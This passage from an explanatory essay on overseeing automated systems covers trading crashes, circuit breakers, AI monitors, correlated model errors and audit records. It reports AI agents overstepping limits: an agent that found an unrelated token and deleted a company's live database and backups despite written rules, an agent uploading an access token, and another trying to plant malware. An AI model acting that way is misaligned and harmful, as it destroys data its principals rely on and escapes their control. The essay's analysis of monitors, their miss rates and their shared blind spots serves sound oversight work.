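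By 2:45:28, the price of the E-Mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes, and standing buy orders had dropped to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the five-second pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The regulators largely agreed. One event can't prove this, since the price might have turned anyway. But the recovery didn't happen simply because the selling program had finished, since the program kept selling until about 2:51 while the price rose. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds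 might be too short after a major news event.

The pause didn't cover individual shares, and trading in them got worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their programs when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could only keep up with a few shares, and a significant number stopped trading completely.

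Each firm's pause was sensible on its own, but so many firms stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Orders to sell "at the market" then matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades after the market closed. This helped people who had sold for a penny, but a firm that had bought shares during the crash and quickly resold them risked having the exchange cancel only one of the two trades. Firms told the regulators that such uncertainty affected their willingness to trade, and in September 2010 the SEC approved clearer rules for cancellations.

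### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost over $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012.

In the days before, Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, so orders carrying that flag started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

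These servers split each customer's order into smaller ones. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested Power Peg without it. On 1 August, Power Peg kept sending orders that no customer wanted. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of some shares and owing $3.15 billion of others.

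From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

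Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If the $2 million limit had stopped orders automatically, it would probably have done so within about a second. Even a stop that took a minute would have been useful, since the eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the servers with those coming in, which would have caught the fault without the need for a dollar limit.

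Knight had no procedure for shutting the servers down, so staff looked for the fault while the servers kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

Rolling back to an earlier version is usually a reasonable response to a fault that appears just after an update, but it helps only if the earlier version still works under current conditions. Knight's did not, because customers' orders already carried the reused flag. Knight should have disconnected the servers before working out what to restore.

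Knight also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to set live prices. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could also send wrong orders.

### New controls on trading

After the 2010 crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this with price bands, which block trades outside a range around the recent price but allow trades within it. Trading pauses only if the price stays at the edge of the band. Price bands are similar to an action envelope, and they would have prevented sales at a penny.

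Market-wide halts date from 1988, after the crash of October 1987, according to the SEC. None took effect on 6 May 2010, because the market as a whole didn't fall far enough. Under the later rules that the SEC describes, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, but neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

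In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to check orders before sending them. Brokers must have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight was therefore already breaking a rule when it failed. It had reviewed its controls mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked, which couldn't reveal any that were missing. The certificate its chief executive signed in March 2012 mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

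Off switches are for faults that get past the other controls. A trading firm's off switch cancels its outstanding orders and blocks new ones. European rules have required trading firms to have one since 2018. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the servers that failed.

A useful off switch has to work when the system it controls is overloaded or broken, so it shouldn't run on the same servers. The people on duty also need practice using it, and permission to use it without phoning a director. Ghanem argues that the authority to halt a system as a last resort should stay with people, because an attack or a shared fault could compromise all the automatic checks at once.

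### Whether halts calm a market

Halts could also make a crash worse. Someone who has to sell today and expects a halt will try to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with and without a market-wide halt. In the model, trading surges as the market approaches the trigger. Prices also swing more sharply, which makes a halt more likely. They report that market data support these predictions.

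In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, falling prices triggered four market-wide trading halts in the United States, the first since October 1997. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that over 28% of shares on the two main exchanges also had at least one individual pause that month, compared with 1.4% in January.

The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' industry association, studied trading around the four market-wide halts. It found that returns steadied and selling pressure eased after trading resumed, and that traders tended to hold back just before a halt rather than rush to trade, as the "magnet effect" would predict. The association's members operate these halts, so it has an interest in the result. Returns might also have steadied without a halt, which the study can't easily rule out.

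China's experience with its new market-wide halts was much worse. They were triggered on 4 and 7 January 2016, and the authorities suspended the system the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustments and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) also found a magnet effect, this time towards the price ceilings of individual shares. By one measure, the effect was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of triggering a market-wide halt, though the evidence came from only a small group of shares.

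The design of the circuit breakers probably explains part of the difference between China and the United States. China paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the pause had good reason to hurry. The American thresholds are six or seven percentage points apart. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests, on theoretical grounds, that circuit breakers could also be improved by halting trading when prices become too volatile instead of when they reach a known level.

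On this evidence, halts can calm a market, but badly placed ones can speed up a crash. The magnet effect matters much less for limits on a single faulty system, because it depends on traders who expect a halt and act before it happens, which Knight's servers were not doing.

### The database that an AI agent deleted

An AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, on 24 April 2026 (the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*). The agent was the programming tool Cursor, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

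The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when a password or key didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an access token, which the agent found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete data. The agent sent one command, which within nine seconds deleted the database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

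The most recent backup PocketOS could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Cursor and PocketOS had both given the agent written rules against destructive actions. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. This "confession" is weak evidence of why the agent broke them, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything. But the deletion supports Crane's view that written rules aren't enough.

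A rate limit wouldn't have helped, since the agent did enormous harm with a single command. Three other parts of an envelope could have contained the damage. A limit on permitted actions would have let the token change only web addresses, and a limit on targets would have confined it to the staging environment. A delay would have made the deletion reversible.

Railway already had such a delay, but only for people using its website. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that these users had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, whereas a program's deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since given programs' deletions the same 48 hours, and says in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that it did so after seeing this incident.

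The two companies disagree about how far Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but accepts that the choice wasn't obvious on Railway's website and that the easiest route gave the token too much power. Crane's complaint about operations seems fair, because even a token for one project might have been able to delete that project's data.

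Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports that Railway eventually recovered the database. The deletion was less permanent than it first appeared, but it still disrupted PocketOS's customers that Saturday.

A rate limit would work better against an accident that deletes many files quickly. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code destroyed a developer's work at that speed. With a limit of ten files a minute, deleting all 48,000 would have taken 80 hours, and the developer would have lost about 17 files in the first 103 seconds. The limit would have to count files instead of commands, because one command can delete a whole folder.

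### How long an undo has to last

People can undo a mistake only if they notice it in time. The agent deleted PocketOS's database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion would have run out on Sunday afternoon. A company that is closed at weekends might not have noticed until Monday. The delay should be longer than the longest likely time to notice the problem plus the time needed to restore the data. But longer delays increase storage costs and can conflict with a legal duty to erase personal information.

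Some actions that look reversible are not. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, concerns a customer whose volume disappeared on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that the 48-hour recovery period in the documentation applied only to deletions on the website. Anyone who knew about the recovery period but had missed this exception would have believed they could recover any volume within 48 hours of deleting it.

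The only reliable way to find out whether an automated system's deletion can be undone is to test it. An organisation can delete a test database the same way the system would, then restore it and time the process. It should also keep at least one copy of its data that the system can't access with its password.

Restoring the original state may also leave some of the harm in place. Reconnecting an isolated computer takes seconds, but if the computer was controlling a hospital's drug pump, a patient may already have missed a dose. An agent can ask people to ignore an email it sent, but they will still know any trade secret they read in it. For an envelope, an action should count as reversible only if people can undo the consequences that matter.

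### Small actions that add up

Every order that Knight's servers sent was small and ordinary. Limits on individual actions can't catch this kind of failure, so an envelope also needs limits on totals. Suppose a customer service agent may refund up to £50 without asking. Ten thousand £50 refunds would total £500,000, and the agent could also pay a £500 refund in ten parts, each within the limit.

Separate limits on each machine can still allow too many actions in total. If a company runs 20 copies of its security software and each may isolate 5 computers a minute, together they can isolate 1,000 in ten minutes. The copies need one shared counter that is fast enough to keep up with them, and they must stop taking new actions if it fails.

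Some harm comes from combinations of actions that no counter tracks. An agent allowed to look up customers and send emails could email out the whole customer list without exceeding either permission. Somebody has to review permissions together, ideally with a red team trying to misuse them. The review will probably miss some combinations, so tripwires on the results are still useful.

### When stopping is dangerous

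An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and switching off its flight controls could kill everyone on board, so designers have to decide what the system should fall back to. When sensors or computers fail on an Airbus jet, for example, the controls switch to simpler rules that give the pilots more direct command. This works only if the pilots have kept track of the situation while the automation was flying.

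Automated systems need a fallback for when they reach a limit or are stopped. If security software reaches its limit on isolating computers during a real attack, releasing all the isolated ones would help the malware spread. It would be safer to keep them isolated, isolate no more and call an analyst. An agent moving a database shouldn't stop halfway and leave some records in each place. It could work on a copy and switch over only when the copy is complete, so that the original stays usable if the agent is stopped at any point.

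The trading firms' pauses on 6 May 2010 were harmful because so many firms withdrew at once. Withdrawing was safe for each firm, and a market can easily manage without one of them, but not without most of them. An organisation won't find this problem by testing only its own off switch.

### Systems that cross organisational boundaries

The 2010 crash spread between markets because traders bought E-Minis in one and sold shares in another, while the five-second pause covered only the E-Mini market. The PocketOS incident involved a model from Anthropic, a tool from Cursor, a token from PocketOS and a command that Railway accepted. Cursor, PocketOS or Railway could have blocked the deletion, but each had some reason to think that another company's safeguards would block it.

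Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that follow agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. Stock exchanges follow agreed rules under which a market-wide halt applies to all of them at once. Nobody can call a similar halt on the open internet. In the OpenAI incident, Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but only OpenAI could switch off the agents, and for three days OpenAI didn't know they were its own.

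Standards for identifying agents, which Reid and colleagues list among the missing pieces, could shorten that delay because the victim would know whom to call. They would help mainly with accidents, since an attacker could leave the identification off. Until such standards exist, each organisation has to limit both what its agents may do to others and what outside programs may do to it. Railway's 48-hour delay is one such limit, since it protects a customer's data no matter who built the agent that sends the command.

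## Using machines to check machines

An action envelope treats every action inside it alike. If a company lets an agent delete files in a test folder, the agent can delete the only copy of last week's work as freely as a file nobody needs. A person could often tell the two apart, but not thousands of times a day. Many organisations therefore use a monitor, an automated system that checks another system's actions and can block them or pass them to a person.

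### How a monitor works

Suppose an agent tries to run a command. Other software holds the command and sends it to the monitor, along with the user's instructions and a record of the agent's actions so far. The monitor scores how likely the command is to be harmful. The software lets the command run if the score is low, blocks it if the score is very high, and otherwise holds it for a reviewer.

A monitor can be a set of fixed rules, a small statistical model or a large language model. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical to have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them.

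Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a monitor that reviews each of the programming agent's actions before it runs, looking for things like mass file deletion. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents that such a monitor should catch. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The agents were doing their assigned jobs but went further than the user intended.

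Checking an action before it runs can prevent harm, but it delays every action, and the monitor can't see the result. Checking just afterwards causes no delay and can cover a whole session, in which several steps that look harmless may add up to something harmful. IT Brief UK describes a system of this kind that OpenAI uses on its internal coding agents. The system reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, grades how serious any problem is, and sends suspicious cases to people.

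Half an hour is soon enough if people can still undo the action, as with a deleted database that the hosting company keeps for 48 hours. It would have been far too late for Knight Capital, which lost about $10 million a minute. UK AISI also decided it needed faster checks after the accident in which an agent spent 34 hours trying to plant malware. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and added monitoring during tests.

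### 100,000 actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, and every flagged action goes to a reviewer. The monitor then flags 95 harmful actions and misses five. It also flags 1,998 harmless ones, so reviewers have 2,093 actions to check. At five minutes each, this takes about 174 hours, which is a day's work for 22 people.

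Only about one flagged action in 22 is harmful, for the same reason that most alarms were false in the nuclear warning example. Reviewers tend to miss rare problems, so they will probably approve some of the 95 harmful actions that the monitor flags. If they approve a fifth of them, 19 harmful actions pass each day in addition to the five the monitor misses, for a total of 24. A perfect monitor would only reduce this to 20, while perfect reviewers would reduce it to five.

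### Moving the threshold

The company can change the minimum score at which the monitor flags an action. The table shows the effect, assuming the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the figures above.

| Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Total flagged | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 73 | 27 | 173 | 14 hours |
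| 0.5% | 87 | 13 | 587 | 49 hours |
| 2% | 95 | 5 | 2,093 | 174 hours |
| 10% | 99 | 1 | 10,089 | 841 hours |

Flagging 2% of harmless actions instead of 0.5% catches eight more harmful ones but takes 125 more hours of review. At £60 an hour, that is just under £1,000 for each additional one caught. Going from 2% to 10% catches four more, at about £10,000 each. If a harmful action does £5,000 of damage on average, 2% is the best of these settings, at least before counting the reviewers' mistakes.

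If the software automatically blocked the 173 highest-scoring actions, in the top row, reviewers would still have 160 hours of work, because most of the actions the monitor flags are uncertain cases. The software would also block 100 harmless actions a day, but reviewers could no longer approve any of the 73 harmful ones by mistake.

Anthropic's figures for its own monitor, reported in gu-log (2026), show a similar trade-off. They come from 10,000 real actions and 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The monitor's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. Adding a second stage cut the false flags to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Because there were only 52 cases, the true figure for misses with both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the invented example, the second stage would cut the reviewers' work from about 715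 hours a day to 40, but let 17 harmful actions through instead of seven.

A monitor's miss rate also depends on which cases it checks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. The same product missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The two results are compatible because these cases were much harder than those behind Anthropic's 17% figure, but a company whose agents often encounter such cases shouldn't rely on the lower figure.

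### When a second monitor adds little

A company that wants to reduce its five missed actions a day might add a second monitor and refer anything that either one flags. If each monitor misses 5% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, the two together miss 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), or about one harmful action every four days. If they fail on exactly the same cases, the second monitor catches nothing new and the two together still miss 5%.

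Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out a formula that also covers the cases in between:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the monitors always fail together. For two monitors that each miss 5%:

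| Correlation | Share that both miss | Harmful actions missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| 0.26 | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 0.36 | 2% | 2 |
| 1 | 5% | 5 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two middle correlations in tests of 15 AI models that judged whether claims were true. The average was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The correlations could be higher or lower for monitors that judge actions rather than claims.

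The second monitor also adds false alarms. If these rarely coincide with the first monitor's, the two together flag almost 4% of harmless actions, which nearly doubles the reviewers' work. The company could instead lower the first monitor's threshold until it flagged that many by itself. Under the bell-curve assumption, this would cut the misses from five a day to about 2.6. Adding a second monitor with a correlation of 0.36 would cut them to two. That may be too small an improvement to justify running another system, though an independent monitor would clearly be worth having.

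### How often AI models make the same mistakes

AI models share many more errors than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random, they would have matched a third of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

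Large panels of models therefore contain less independent judgement than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel did no better than its best member. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and counted a model as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of these errors are debatable.

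Using a second model from a different company helps little. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. Under another way of reading the models' judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as whether they were related, so a company choosing a second monitor should probably prioritise accuracy over a different brand. A different type of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge made mistakes on the same cases, so passing doubtful cases from one to the other gained little.

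The problem may also grow as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Two better models could still miss less together than two weaker ones, because each makes fewer mistakes. But the second model would catch a smaller share of what the first missed.

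The best evidence for using several models comes from software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI agents write 48 programs to the same specification and ran them on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures had been independent. These shared errors reduced the benefit of having several programs, but taking the majority answer of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ghanem cites a less favourable result from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), in which combining five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

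### Measuring independence

The supplier's name is a poor guide to whether a monitor is independent of the agent it checks, so Ghanem proposes measuring independence directly. Testers give the monitor two sets of harmful actions, one produced by the agent and one from elsewhere, and divide its miss rate on the first set by its miss rate on the second. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the monitor misses 15% of the agent's harmful actions but only 5% of the others, the ratio is 3, and the monitor is worst at catching the actions the company most needs it to catch.

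Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of error and repeating the test whenever either model changes. The two sets must be about equally difficult, or the ratio will partly reflect the difference in difficulty. Finding enough of the agent's own errors may also be hard, because people have to notice them first.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find errors that two models share without anyone needing to know the right answers. For example, testers ask two models separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that says yes to both questions must be wrong about one, so if both models do this, they share an error. The test gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because two models that both say 61 is larger and not smaller are also wrong, but appear to agree on the correct answer.

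Another option is a checker that isn't an AI model, such as a short program that compares each payment with a list of approved accounts. Such a program has none of a language model's blind spots. Ghanem favours these checks wherever they exist, but they cover only errors somebody has written a rule for.

### Eight coders and a safety lead

Extra checkers can also help less than expected for reasons other than shared blind spots. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of one manager agent and eight coding agents, all running on the same model, with a single agent doing the same job. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

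In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so a good result on one task did not guarantee a good result on another.

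The researchers then tried several ways to close the gap. They had separate agents review the coders' work, the coders review one another's, and the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program. None of this reliably helped. A group chat made some difference to the sepsis program with two of the models, but it was unreliable overall.

Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and able to change any file, including other coders' work, worked better. A lead alone didn't help every model. The most reliable arrangement was a lead plus a written safety specification from the manager, which brought teams on the sepsis task back to about the level of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues found similar results when teams wrote consulting proposals, although only some of the models had shown a clear gap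 between teams and single agents on that task.

Much of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, found fewer problems, and were less likely to try to fix those they found. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

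The study covers only Claude models, and its agents built programs instead of approving actions. Still, it suggests that if a company gives eight monitors one part of a system each, it should also make one of them responsible for the whole result, with the power to stop it.

### A monitor can get worse unnoticed

In December 2026, UK AISI reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on its tests of new models before release. Its May report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew partly on 25 expert interviews, had warned that this was likely. The later technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the properties were weakening faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques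 are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

A company could easily fail to notice such a change in its own monitor. Suppose the company upgrades its agents, and the monitor now catches 85% of their harmful actions instead of 95%. The monitor then misses 15 harmful actions a day instead of five. But the number of actions it flags each day falls only from 2,093 to 2,083, so reviewers would have no reason to suspect a problem.

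### What people still have to do

Someone has to test the monitor regularly, and planting known errors is the most practical way. Checking a random sample of the actions it let through would rarely find a harmful one, because only five of those 97,907 actions are harmful. Reviewing 500 a day would take about 42 hours of work each day and find a harmful action roughly every 39 days. If testers instead plant 100 harmful actions and the monitor catches 95, they know the same day that its true catch rate on such actions is probably between 89% and 98%.

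People also have to set the thresholds. This means weighing the harm the company will accept against the work of reviewing more cases, so someone responsible for both should set them. An engineer who raises the threshold because the review queue is too long has made that decision for the company, perhaps without realising it.

Reviewers still have to judge the cases that the monitor refers to them. A score of 0.7 doesn't help them much, so they need independent evidence about the action, as in any approval step. They should also record why they allowed or refused an action, so that the company can use those reasons to correct the monitor.

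### Does this only move the problem?

The main argument for monitors is that nothing else can judge so many actions in context. Without a monitor, reviewing all 100,000 actions for five minutes each would take over 8,300 hours a day, or more than 1,000 people, compared with the 22 needed with one. Fixed limits work at any volume, but they don't catch mistaken deletions that they permit. A language model monitor usually needs a second or more to assess an action, though, so it can't check trades that a chip prepares in under a microsecond.

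The main argument against automated monitors is that they shift the unchecked decision from the system to the monitor. Nearly 98,000 actions a day go ahead without human review because the monitor gave them a low score. Adding a second monitor to check the first raises the same problem, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that each new monitor may add less than the last.

Although that objection is correct, moving the decision is still useful. People can't examine 100,000 actions a day, but they can spend a week testing one monitor and repeat the test after every upgrade. The test covers only the kinds of harm somebody thought of. How much the missed actions matter depends on what they could do. If each of the five costs the company a £50 refund, it can tolerate them. But if one could delete the only copy of a hospital's records, the company should remove that action from the agent's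 envelope, however well the monitor performs.

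## Review after the event and responsibility

The monitor in the last example lets nearly 98,000 actions a day go ahead without a person checking them first. Reviewers can examine some of them afterwards. This is too late to prevent the action, but they can spend weeks on a single case if it matters enough.

Reviewers can find errors, correct the rules that produced them, compensate the people harmed and establish who was responsible. Each task needs different information. A company that knows only that its system caused a loss can compensate the customer. To correct the rule, it must also know why the loss happened, and to hold somebody responsible, it must know what that person could have seen and done at the time.

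Finding the causes of an accident and assigning blame for it can conflict, because people who expect punishment have a reason to hide mistakes. In aviation, international rules separate the two tasks by having accident investigators look for causes to prevent future accidents and leave blame to others. NASA has also collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots since 1976.

### A strike that nobody could trace

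On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that Project Maven's computer vision had helped identify the targets.

The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, reports that when reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that the technology officer had described.

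The review established that someone had died, but not whether software had picked the target, so nobody could use it to correct the software. The student's brother says the family received no compensation from the US military. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

### What a record has to contain

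An outsider should be able to reconstruct the whole decision cycle from the record, without relying on anyone's memory.

| What the outsider needs to know | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| What the machine observed | The input itself, its source and date, and any expected data that didn't arrive |
| What it inferred | The classification and score, the alternatives it ranked lower, and the exact version of the software, settings and limits |
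| What people saw and did | The contents of the screen, each person's name, how long they had and how long they took, and any warning they overrode |
| What the machine did | Each command, when the machine sent it, and which system accepted it |
| What happened next | The result, and any later complaint or correction |

The record needs to include a copy of the input, not just a link to the database. If somebody corrects the database after a strike, a reviewer who follows the link will see the target listed as a school, even though the officers saw it listed as a naval base.

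The recordings from the USS Vincennes didn't include what the officers called out to one another, which is partly why there are still several competing explanations for the false reports that the aircraft was descending.

Accurate clocks matter more at machine speed. If two exchanges' clocks differ by 50 milliseconds, an investigator can't tell on which exchange a 25-millisecond price swing started.

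Reviewers need longer records for AI agents, including every web page and file the agent read. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for these records, because a language model's output is partly random and the developer may have replaced the model since. Asking the agent to explain itself is no better, as the "confession" in the PocketOS case showed.

The system under review shouldn't be able to edit or delete its own record. One common protection is to give each entry a checksum calculated from that entry and the checksum before it. Changing an old entry then changes every later checksum, so anyone outside the organisation who kept a copy of the latest one can detect the alteration. However, the checksums can't show that something was never recorded.

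### How many cases to check

Few organisations can review everything, so they take a sample. Suppose a system makes an error in one action out of 1,000, at random. The chance that a single action is correct is 0.999, and the chance that all *n* actions in a random sample are correct is 0.999ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, reviewers need a sample large enough to bring that figure down to 5%. For an error rate *p*:

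(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, while ln(1 − p) is close to −p when errors are rare.

| Error rate | Sample needed | Work at 30 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1.5 million hours |

By the same formula, if reviewers check a sample of 3,000 actions and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Agents that take 100,000 actions a day could still make almost 100 errors a day at that rate.

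These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 60%, they need to review about 5,000 cases instead of 3,000. Finding an error is also much easier than measuring how common it is. Three errors in 3,000 cases are consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340.

### Checking the dangerous cases more often

Reviewers who choose actions purely at random spend most of their time on ones that could do little harm. For example, the hospital's software changes 1,000 prescriptions a day, or 30,000 a month. Suppose 1,000 of the monthly changes involve drugs such as insulin, where a wrong dose can kill, and five of those 1,000 are wrong. Staff have time to review 1,500 of the month's changes afterwards.

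If reviewers choose at random, they will look at about 50 of the dangerous changes and have only a 23% chance of seeing any of the five errors. If they review all 1,000 dangerous changes and a random 500 of the others, they will see all five. But they will check fewer ordinary prescriptions, so the smallest error rate they would probably notice among those rises from about 1 in 480 to about 1 in 170.

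A weighted sample also gives a misleading error rate unless somebody corrects for the weighting. Suppose staff find the five dangerous errors and one ordinary one. Six errors in 1,500 reviewed changes is a rate of 0.4%. But staff reviewed only one in 58 of the 29,000 ordinary changes, so the one error they found there suggests about 58 among all the ordinary changes. Adding the five dangerous errors gives a corrected estimate of 63 errors in 30,000 changes, or about 0.2%.

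Reviewers who check a sample of the most dangerous cases plus some random ones need to know which cases are dangerous. If that rating comes from the machine, or from the same data the machine used, one mistake can both cause the harm and keep the case from being selected as dangerous. The random cases should therefore be drawn from everything the machine rated as safe.

### Errors too rare to sample

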